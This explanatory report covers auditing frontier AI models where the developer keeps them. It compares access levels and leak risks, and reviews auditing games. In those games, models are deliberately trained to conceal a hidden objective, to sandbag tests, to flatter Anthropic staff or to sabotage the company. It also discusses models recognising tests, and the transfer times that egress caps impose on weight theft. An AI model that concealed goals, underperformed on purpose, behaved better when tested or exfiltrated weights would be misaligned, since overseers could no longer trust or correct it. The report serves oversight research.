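# Auditing frontier AI systems in place: inspecting weights, logs and training data without moving them

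## What auditors want to examine and why it is hard to move

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI system whose abilities are at or near the best anyone has achieved. The few companies that build such systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish their own accounts of the dangers and their precautions. An outside audit checks those accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

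Much of the information auditors want is in the model's weights, the logs of what the model has done, and the training data. The developer controls the computers that hold all of this and has reasons to keep it there. In an in-place audit, the information stays on those computers or on a protected machine, and the auditor examines it there or sends code to do so.

### Weights, logs and training data

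A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a text, and they depend on both the weights and the text. With the weights and activations, an auditor can look for things that do not show in the model's answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that may be pandering to its users' politics. An auditor who can only ask questions can compare the answers given to self-declared liberals and conservatives, but however many pairs match, the next pair may not. An auditor with the activations can train a classifier to predict from them alone which kind of user is speaking. If the classifier fails, the model has probably not kept that information and so cannot act on it. This inference depends on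 the quality of the classifier, and Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect, but it also applies to inputs that nobody has tried.

Logs are the stored records of a model's inputs, outputs and actions, sometimes including its written reasoning, or chain of thought. The record of a single conversation or task is a transcript. An auditor can learn what a model is able to do from its weights, but needs logs to learn what it did, for whom and under which settings. Brundage and colleagues describe how the same weights can behave differently once a developer changes the standing instructions, relaxes a filter, adds a tool or sends some users' requests to another model. An auditor who tested only the weights would miss the effects of these changes. Auditors can also check the developer's candour by drawing logs at random, instead of depending on examples the company chose to show.

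Auditors examine training data to find out why a model behaves as it does. Casper and colleagues cite two earlier dataset audits that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training sets. With access to the data, an auditor can also look for poisoning (text planted to make the model misbehave), judge whether the developer used copyrighted work lawfully, and check whether the training set contained questions from a published test, in which case a high score may reflect memory. An auditor who has only the finished weights cannot recover a complete list of sources.

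### How much the auditor sees

The terms for degrees of access come from software testing. The table below shows the four levels that Brundage and colleagues describe, each with an example of the kind of task that Casper and colleagues list for it.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A task it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and study the outputs | Ask for working attack code in many different wordings and count how often the model supplies it |
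| Grey-box | Part of the inner workings: chain of thought, the probabilities of possible next words, some activations | Use the probabilities to steer a search for prompts that defeat the safeguards |
| White-box | All activations, the weights and the architecture | Calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and build an attack from the result |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, logs, internal records, special versions of the model | Search the training set for abusive material |

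White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor may read the whole training set without having access to the weights. Researchers use these labels less consistently than the table suggests, so a reader who learns only that an auditor had "grey-box access" can't tell exactly what the auditor could examine. Brundage and colleagues count chain of thought as grey-box, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows it under black-box access. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that can bring out abilities the developer tried to remove, is white-box for Casper and colleagues and outside-the-box for Brundage and colleagues.

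Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an auditor run any computation on the weights but not copy them. Every attack, interpretability method and fine-tuning test they list as possible with full white-box access is also possible with this restricted kind. In principle, then, auditors can leave the weights where they are without giving up any of these techniques, but they say that designing an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for rigorous auditing is an open research problem. Experiments are needed to determine how much each increase in access improves an audit.

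Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which express how far an outsider can rely on an audit's conclusions.

- AAL-1, limited assurance, takes weeks or a few months. The auditor tests several versions of one system through the developer's interface, reads a limited set of documents and takes the company's word for much of the rest.
- AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months and adds grey-box access, interviews, samples of training and testing logs and parts of the training data.
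- AAL-3, high assurance, runs for years, with white-box access to all models, the training data and authority to examine anything.
- AAL-4, very high assurance, is continuous, and should hold up even if the company is trying hard to deceive the auditor. The authors have in mind the confidence that states would want before relying on a treaty.

They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000–$600,000 and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026 and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, if there was heavy investment. The auditor handles more sensitive material at each level, so confidentiality is hardest to protect in the audits that would be most valuable.

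### What outsiders received at the start of 2026

Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, the same access as an ordinary user. A few had early or privileged access, but even they rarely if ever saw training data, model internals or basic documentation of how the developer had trained the model. The deepest access came in pilots with government institutes in Britain and the United States and with two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research. As far as the authors knew, this access consisted of tests through an API (the interface by which one program sends requests to another), some chain of thought, versions of the model with their refusals removed, a few unpublished documents, one staff interview and private assurances from the company on specific points.

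Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the British institute also had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model of 2025. Evaluators faced low limits on how many requests they could send, and providers under heavy load sometimes swapped in a weaker version of a model without telling them. Several people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR, Apollo and similar bodies, so they know these conditions at first hand but also have an interest in wider access. Conditions had changed little by September 2026, when *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reported that most third-party evaluations still gave evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems.

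### Sending a copy, connecting from outside, or going in

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to give the auditor a copy of the material. The auditor can then work on familiar machines and tools without the developer watching. But the developer cannot recall a copy once it is handed over, and two leaks illustrate the risk.

In February 2023 Meta began to share LLaMA, a new language model, with outside researchers. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish report in a post on the AI Alignment Forum that it appeared on the message board 4chan a week after the announcement. The full model, including its weights, went onto BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. In January 2024 a model with 70 billion weights leaked from the French company Mistral. According to reports that Volkov and colleagues cite, Mistral had shared the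 full model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them put it online. Mistral's chief executive responded by suggesting that the page hosting the leaked file add an attribution. Mistral could probably do little else, because a developer has no practical way to withdraw a file once strangers hold it on machines that nobody can list.

Neither leak came from an audit, as Volkov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Mistral's partners had the model to build applications with it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describe LLaMA's recipients as researchers doing safety and security work, which would bring that case closer to an audit. Volkov and colleagues instead describe a planned slow release to researchers and partners.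 Sharing weights for an audit carries the same risk, because the developer relies on everyone who receives them and a leak caused by one lapse can't be undone. Charnock and colleagues think a leak by an evaluator is unlikely, and they may be right, but even a small chance of an irreversible loss is a reason to look for another arrangement.

The auditor can instead connect remotely, sending requests and receiving results while the weights, logs and data stay on the developer's servers. This is safer than a copy, but the results can reveal more about the model than is obvious. Casper and colleagues warn that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect them. A small subset of the weights is of little use to a thief, but the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct the weights. One step of a model multiplies a list of *n* input numbers, *x*,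 by a table of weights, *W*, to give an output *y* = *Wx*. Someone who records *n* independent inputs and their outputs has enough equations to solve for every entry of *W*. Charnock and colleagues point out that researchers have worked out hidden details of a model's size even from next-word probabilities, which are a standard part of grey-box access.

A remote connection set up for an auditor can also let other people in. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort the threats by the attacker's resources and by how much intent each requires. The threats range from an access key posted publicly by mistake to a state intelligence service breaking into the evaluator's systems. One defence they list is to limit bandwidth, so that a large theft is slow and easier to notice. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a network in a given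 time, also slows an honest auditor.

The remaining option is to audit the system where it is held, either by visiting in person or by sending code to run there. For visits, Volkov and colleagues propose secure reading rooms like those that intelligence agencies use, where visitors surrender their phones at the door, work freely inside and carry no storage devices out. They do not know how much this would reduce productivity, and ask whether the loss would be 20 per cent or a factor of ten. In one scheme for sending code that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits the finished tests to run on the real ones.

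Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation for security reasons but call it currently unfeasible, because no global body for AI has the standing that the International Atomic Energy Agency has for nuclear facilities, and governments may treat foreign inspectors as spies. This objection is strong against compulsory inspections across borders but much weaker against visits that a company agrees to, which Tlaie and Farrell recommend in the meantime. An auditor with an insider's access also does not always have to be on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving evaluators access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk work, and notes that in theory they could work remotely, as some employees do.

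### Whose confidentiality is at stake

The most obvious risk is to the developer's secrets. A rival could use the weights to run the product itself, or use the data and methods to build something like it. The public also has an interest in keeping these secrets safe. Brundage and colleagues observe that stolen weights run without the protections that surround the developer's own service, and an evaluator's notes on how to get past a safety filter would help the people the filter is meant to stop. Charnock and colleagues add that an auditor who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that developers already face a larger version of this risk, since they regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

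Auditors also need to protect their unpublished tests, because a test is informative only if the model has not been trained on it. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data, which can spoil a test for later use. These researchers want audit environments in which the developer can neither observe nor influence the tests. This conflicts with the developer's interest in protecting the weights. Giving the auditor a copy of the model would best protect the tests but leave the weights most exposed. Running the tests on the developer's machines protects the weights but exposes the tests, unless something like a secure enclave, a processor mode that hides a computation even from the machine's operator, shields both.

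Access to logs and training data also affects the people whose information they contain. Logs contain what users typed, which may include medical worries, business plans or other people's names. Training sets contain personal details and creative work by people who never dealt with the developer. These people have no say in a non-disclosure agreement between developer and auditor. Privacy law limits access to some datasets, as Brundage and colleagues note. Even if the records stay in the building, audit results can expose individuals. Tlaie and Farrell describe attacks that infer from a model's outputs whether a particular record was in its training data, and they warn that someone could use published performance or bias figures in a similar way. They suggest differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise to results so that the results reveal little about any one person.

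Hurel and colleagues have tried to set out the developer's side of these risks systematically. Their access-and-risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. "High" means the access is a primary means of attack, without which the harm would be much harder to cause; "medium" means it helps materially; "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. The extract below covers the entries most relevant to audits.

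| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading outputs | Medium | Low | – | Low |
| Reading weights and activations | High | Medium | – | High |
| Changing weights | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | High |

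Every kind of access carries some risk. Even questioning a model is rated a medium risk for theft, because a rival can train an imitation on enough of its answers. Auditors who fine-tune a model must be able to change its weights, which Hurel and colleagues judge the most dangerous kind of access. They recommend confining such work to an isolated environment. Training data does not give a thief the model itself, but it is a large part of what is needed to reproduce it.

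The ratings are expert opinion, gathered through three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in total, in a project that Google supported. The authors call the ratings indicative. Their examples of past incidents are mostly thefts, leaks and misuse outside any evaluation, so the matrix doesn't show how often auditors cause harm. It also has no row for the logs of a deployed system, where much of the confidential information belongs to users.

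Hurel and colleagues cover only closed models, and Brundage and colleagues mostly do the same. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so an auditor can download them and run any white-box test on their own machines. But publishing the weights does not make the training data public, and users' conversations stay with whichever company hosts the model. To find out what the model learned from or what it has done in use, an auditor still needs access to data on someone else's machines.

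## Two experiments on how much access an audit needs

Auditing a model where the developer keeps it takes more effort than testing it through an API, and is worth it only if the weights, activations and training data reveal things that the model's answers do not. Two experiments have tested whether they do. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a model and asked teams with different levels of access to find it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained automated auditors under many combinations of access, data and computing power and compared their scores.

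### The auditing game

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a fault on purpose, and auditors who have not been told what it is try to find it. Because the researchers know the fault, they can tell whether an audit has succeeded, which is rarely possible with an ordinary model.

The fault in Anthropic's game concerned reward models, which developers often use to score a chatbot's answers during training. They then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot can learn to earn high scores with answers that nobody wants. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers trained a model to have this fault. First they trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on text that included invented documents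 about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, and some were harmful, such as avoiding advice to see a doctor. Then the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal it.

A user would notice only the model's odd habits. To win, an auditor had to find the one motive behind them, which was to please reward models by exploiting their known errors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team with only an API failed.

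This result supports deeper access, but it depends on a single losing team. The comparison also changed access to the weights and the training data at the same time, so it can't show which made the difference. This matters for in-place audits because a developer might agree to open only one of them.

### How much the training data contributed

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, to play it repeatedly. The agent could chat with the model, inspect its activations and search its training data by meaning. It found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions, and often stuck to an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Both the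 interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning.

These two aids overlapped. The main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into features a person can label, such as "chocolate in recipes". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text lacked the documents about the Oxford study. They worry that the tool was mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating data. If so, an auditor with the weights but no training data might have done little better than the team with the API.

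In 2026 they tried a tool that does not need the incriminating documents, called a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two extra copies of the audited model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and estimates the original activation as *ĥ*. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The descriptions become more informative during training because a description that captures what the activation encodes allows a better reconstruction.

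Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this tool on generic text and gave it to a new auditing agent. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without access to the model's training data, against less than 3 per cent with other tools. In a typical successful attempt, the agent prompted the model until it displayed one of its habits, ran the tool over the response, and read descriptions that labelled the habit as a known reward-model bias. The activations therefore contained the answer, and an auditor could reach it without the training data, though most attempts failed.

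Several details make the result a weaker guide to what outsiders could do. Anthropic built the model, the tool and the marking scheme, and the researchers changed the scheme to give more credit for evidence from activations because they thought an earlier version had undervalued it. They also read activations from a layer where previous work had located the relevant feature. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them. An outsider would not know in advance which layer to choose. The descriptions also often contain invented details, so auditors have to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means.

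The auditor also has to train modified copies of the model to use the tool, so permission to read activations isn't enough. For an open model with 27 billion weights, one stage of that training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. An outside auditor could do this to a closed model only with the developer's help and probably on the developer's machines.

Training data was still the quicker route when agents could search it well. Agents with only the first-stage data, which included the invented documents, did better than agents with the data from every stage. Those with all the data tended to assume the fault came from the later stages and searched there first, so an auditor with a complete archive still needs a good idea of where to look.

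### When questions are enough

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether the advantage of internal access holds across a wider range of faults. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each version with different tools and submitted ten guesses at its planted behaviour.

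With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using any activations. It had another model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. The next two best tools were also black-box. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on some of the easier models. On models with stricter training against confession, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points, partly because the investigator followed false leads from noisy readings.

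A black-box method can succeed where white-box tools fail, as one planted behaviour shows. The model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the white-box tools helped. The black-box tool that worked made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how it treated people from different companies. This method worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

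The best black-box tools require an auditor to do things a chat window doesn't allow: choose the first words of a reply, remove the chat format or make the model continue in the user's role. A developer could allow all of this without exposing the weights, so improving the interface may be an easier first step than arranging an in-place audit. But it would not be enough for every model. On the hardest group in AuditBench, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

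Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pando* that comparisons of this kind can mislead because a white-box tool may appear to succeed when the auditor could have got the same information by asking the model. They trained 720 copies of a small model to follow simple hidden rules, for example on whether to buy a car with certain features. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. The auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

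When the explanations were true, asking for them matched or beat every white-box method. When they were false or missing, the best methods, which measure how strongly each input affects the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let *D* be the decisions the auditor has seen, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. If Acc is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the listed information, then

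0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

The term *I* measures how much someone who already has the rest of the information learns about the decision from the tool's output. If they learn nothing, *I* is zero and access to the internals cannot improve the prediction.

So black-box audits should do best when what a model writes reveals its behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) supports this with a different set of planted biases. The more often a model's written reasoning mentioned its bias, the more often a black-box auditor found it, with a correlation of 0.79.

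But an auditor may not know whether the words are reliable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game with models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The black-box methods failed against models trained to imitate a weaker one. Classifiers trained on activations did better, but also flagged harmless models with odd habits, which the opposing team had added to confuse them. A short round of training on one correct answer worked best. It restored full performance in every underperforming model, though it sometimes improved honest models too. It also requires permission to change weights, which Hurel and colleagues rate the most dangerous form of access.

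### Trading access for data or computing power

The experiments so far compare one tool or type of access with another. Goyal and colleagues ask instead whether an auditor who is refused access can make up for it with something else. They vary three resources:

- access, from the output alone to the raw scores or word probabilities behind it, and then to one hidden layer after another, starting nearest the output;
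- data, meaning the number of queries to the model;
- computing power, which they represent by the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network that performs the audit.

For each combination of access and data, the researchers train a probe on cases where they know the right answer and test it on other cases. They then draw lines through the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a line connects a combination with much access and little data to one with little access and much data, more data can fully make up for less access. If no amount of data lets an auditor with little access reach the same score, the extra access is indispensable.

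Their first task is to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The second is to detect when a developer answers a query with the model's response to some other input. The third is to tell whether a language model is lying. For the second and third, they report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

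| Task | Models audited | Outputs alone | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Accurate with 100 queries and a large probe | Cuts the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04–0.10 with medium or large probes |
| Detect substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC about 0.50 | Adds 0.08 with the raw score, 0.06 with the last hidden layer and 0.05 with the first | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, mainly at higher access |
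| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | AUROC 0.78–0.91, depending on the model | Adds 0.13 with one hidden layer, then 0.01 or less per layer | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

The fairness results most strongly support auditing without access to the model's internals. A fairness gap is by definition a property of outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages well. A larger probe also reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10. For this kind of audit, a regulator might do better to demand a generous query allowance than access to the activations.

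Detecting substituted answers requires access to more than the answers themselves. In the experiment, the dishonest developer swaps the auditor's query for an input that reverses the model's decision but leaves its apparent confidence about the same. An auditor who sees only "yes" or "no" cannot detect the swap, even with more queries or a larger probe. Access to the first hidden layer makes the mismatch easier to detect, probably because that layer is closest to the input and retains traces of it that later layers have lost. Even so, the average AUROC in the table rises only to about 0.7. The risk is greatest when a developer relays queries and answers. Auditors who can run the model themselves and confirm which input it processed no longer depend on such a detector.

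Lie detection falls between the two. The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing layer, but the best result, 0.98, needed both more data and hidden-layer access. How well data substituted for access also varied by model. On Mistral's model, extra data could replace the hidden layers. Full access improved the score by 0.21 on that model but by only 0.08 on Google's Gemma, so a rule calibrated on one model could require too much or too little access on another.

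Nearly all the gain came from the layer closest to the output, so an auditor looking for this kind of lie may not need the full set of activations. Requesting fewer would expose less of the model and reduce the data sent out if the analysis takes place elsewhere.

The high scores hold only for the kind of lie the probes were trained on, in which the model had a hidden instruction to deceive the user about a factual statement. Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on other kinds of lie. In one, the model denied knowing something when the user announced a harmful purpose. In another, the model changed the answer it gave in neutral conditions when it was put under pressure. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind to 0.67 on the others. For answers that changed under pressure, it was close to chance, at 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral.

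More training data usually made these results slightly worse, and so did more access for some kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. That instruction was not in the probes' input, but the model had processed it, so its activations could carry traces of it. An auditor of a real system seldom knows which kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is a better guide to performance than 0.99.

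### From test models to frontier models

Goyal and colleagues' comparison of these resources is the broadest, but it covers only part of what an in-place auditor would want. Two of the three tasks use tiny classifiers with five input numbers. The third uses language models of a practical size, but only open-weight ones and ready-made examples. The access scale ends at activations, so it excludes the weights themselves and the training data, which was so important in Anthropic's game. The scores reflect only the probes the researchers tried, so other methods might achieve more with the same resources.

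Researchers usually plant behaviours with a short, narrow round of training, which can leave conspicuous traces in the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore think such models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults developed more diffusely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool's gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

The error could also be in the opposite direction, because many test models were specially trained to conceal their behavior and an ordinary model may not have been. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's usual pre-release audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not trained to hide the sabotage. One person working with an auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and cleared both harmless ones.

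Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model in which nobody had planted anything, to look for signs that it recognised a test as a test. This matters to auditors because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. In a test of destructive behaviour while coding, the autoencoder's descriptions contained such signs in 16 per cent of cases, according to Anthropic, although the model never mentioned a test in its output. The figure was 26 per cent on a well-known coding benchmark and below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on.

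Nobody can check these readings against what the model represented, but they moved in the expected direction when the researchers made the prompts more realistic or altered the activations directly. The readings also missed some cases. In a simulated blackmail scenario, the tool found fewer signs than appeared in the model's written reasoning, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 points in each long response.

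The researchers could verify the cause of another fault in Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language, and the outputs alone did not show why. Descriptions of the activations indicated that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of the other language long before it replied. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the matching replies in the original language, and they found such examples. They needed the outputs, the activations and the training data to trace the fault, and as Anthropic's own researchers they could consult all three.

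## Limits on outgoing data at Anthropic and what they do to remote audits

Anthropic's own researchers can analyse a model's activations inside the company's network. An outside auditor working remotely, even with permission to read the activations, would have to transfer them out of that network, and Anthropic has restricted outgoing traffic since May 2025.

That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023, since revised several times). Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution and had not established that Opus 4 needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) mentions more than 100 new security controls,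 many of them established practice at other security-conscious companies. It describes one control, a limit on outgoing data (an egress limit), as more unusual and experimental. Anthropic's October 2024 list of planned ASL-3 security measures did not include an egress limit.

### How the limit works

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold model weights. A password can leave a network in an instant, but frontier model weights are so large that a thief would have to sustain a transfer of terabytes. The limit slows that transfer, which gives security staff longer to notice it. A low limit also makes unusual traffic easier to spot, and the security system can then block it.

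Anthropic called the controls preliminary. It expected to lower the limits over time until an attacker would find it very difficult to steal a model undetected, even after breaking into much of the rest of the company's systems. The work had already been useful because staff had to find out what data was leaving the network, and how, before they could restrict it.

The ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and employees with little access, but not the most capable state attackers or "sophisticated insiders". In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An outside evaluator with an employee's access to those systems would fit that definition. The egress limit would still slow down a dishonest evaluator, but Anthropic does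 not claim that its protections as a whole would stop one.

### How long a model takes to leave

The time a transfer takes is its size divided by its rate:

*t* = *S* / *R*

Here *S* is the size in bits, *R* is the rate in bits per second and *t* is the time in seconds. Anthropic gives no figure for its cap, so the following example is hypothetical.

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, occupies 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), roughly the speed of a good home connection, a thief would need about 22 hours to copy it out. At 1 Mbit/s the transfer would take about 93 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. The right cap on outgoing data therefore depends on how quickly the company can detect a theft and respond.

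The calculation needs a safety margin. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), recommends setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, because an incomplete or less precise copy may still be dangerous. That margin reduces the 93 days to about nine. RAND also warns that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous, since it protects only data that is slow to move.

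A developer cannot set the same low cap everywhere, because a commercial model has to send answers to its users. RAND estimates that three words make about four tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. At six characters a word, including the space, a token takes about 4.5 bytes. A service that sent out a trillion tokens a day would need over 400 Mbit/s for the text alone. A research cluster serves no customers, so a developer can restrict its outgoing data much more tightly. White-box audits would probably run on such a cluster.

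### The same cap applied to an auditor

Suppose the trillion-weight model has 100 layers, each producing 16,384 numbers for every token, and stores each number in two bytes. The activations for one token then take up 100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or about 3.3 megabytes. For a million tokens, they take up about 3.3 terabytes, more than three times the size of the model.

The table below compares this with other material an auditor might want. The 10 TB training set is also hypothetical, though RAND mentions a rumour that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 had a larger one. Each score takes four bytes.

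| Material | Size | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 10 TB | 9 days | 2.5 years |
| All activations for a million tokens | 3.3 TB | 3 days | 303 days |
| The weights | 1 TB | 22 hours | 93 days |
| One layer's activations for a million tokens | 33 GB | 44 minutes | 3 days |
| The text of those million tokens | 4.5 MB | 0.4 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 10,000 finished scores | 40 KB | Under 0.01 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

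A million tokens, or about 750,000 words, is not much for an audit, since a few dozen long agent transcripts could use it up. Yet at the lower rate, exporting every activation from those tokens would take ten months, longer than stealing the whole model. A developer could not easily make an exception for auditors, because a connection fast enough for them would also be fast enough to remove the weights.

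Choosing carefully which data to send can shorten the transfer. In the lie-detection experiment by Goyal and colleagues, one hidden layer gave nearly all the benefit of full access, and sending one layer would take three days. But an auditor may have to try several layers before finding a useful one, and each additional layer would take another three days.

The practical way to work within these limits is to run the analysis on the developer's machines and send out only the results. If the auditor's program computes a suspicion score for each transcript there, 10,000 scores can leave in less than a second. Some tools could hardly be used any other way, such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which is built from copies of the audited model and would be as slow and as dangerous to move out as the model itself.

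Working this way makes the auditor depend on the developer, which has to supply computing power next to the weights and let the auditor's software in. Because the activations stay with the developer, a second team cannot check the analysis later unless it gets the same access. The auditor also has to trust that the developer's machines ran the right program on the right model, since an egress limit does not verify this.

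### RAND's three ways to work with protected weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and drew up five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the last. Level 3, which should stop cybercrime syndicates and most insiders, bars even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. They must use an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND was writing about a company's own employees, but the three interfaces it suggests would also suit an in-place audit.

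1. Users can call only functions that the security team has reviewed. One might accept text and return the model's answer or next-word probabilities. Others, for trusted researchers, would support fine-tuning without showing anyone the weights.
2. Users can run any code they like in a secure environment, but the environment limits the total output. RAND suggests a ceiling of less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year.
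3. Users can work freely on a network with no outside connections, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. This is the most flexible arrangement, and resembles the reading rooms that Volkov and colleagues propose, but it is expensive and hard to extend to many people.

The first interface is awkward for an auditor who does not know in advance which calculations will be useful, because each new method needs another security review. RAND warns that reviewers must consider what a function could reveal over many calls as well as in one. The second interface suits exploratory work better. RAND's example is a server that accepts code and data through one channel and returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour through another. RAND equates this limit with about 100 bits per second, but it is about 890. At 400 kilobytes an hour, sending out the hypothetical 1 TB model would take about 285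 years, and sending the 10,000 scores would take six minutes.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte. In the hypothetical model, an auditor could use it to export every activation for about 230 words of text, or one layer's activations for about 23,000 words. The same quota would cover 25,000 files of 10,000 scores each. But it allows more than RAND's annual ceiling. Fifty researchers, RAND's example, could together take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of the model. A developer that adopted the scheme for auditors would need to limit their combined output as well as each person's.

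Many of the tools auditors would bring do not yet fit any of these arrangements. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives its users full access to the weights. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to address a similar problem by giving its researchers good tools "without direct access to model weights". If developers build such tools for their own staff, outside auditors could use them too, but the auditors would then depend on software written by the company they are auditing.

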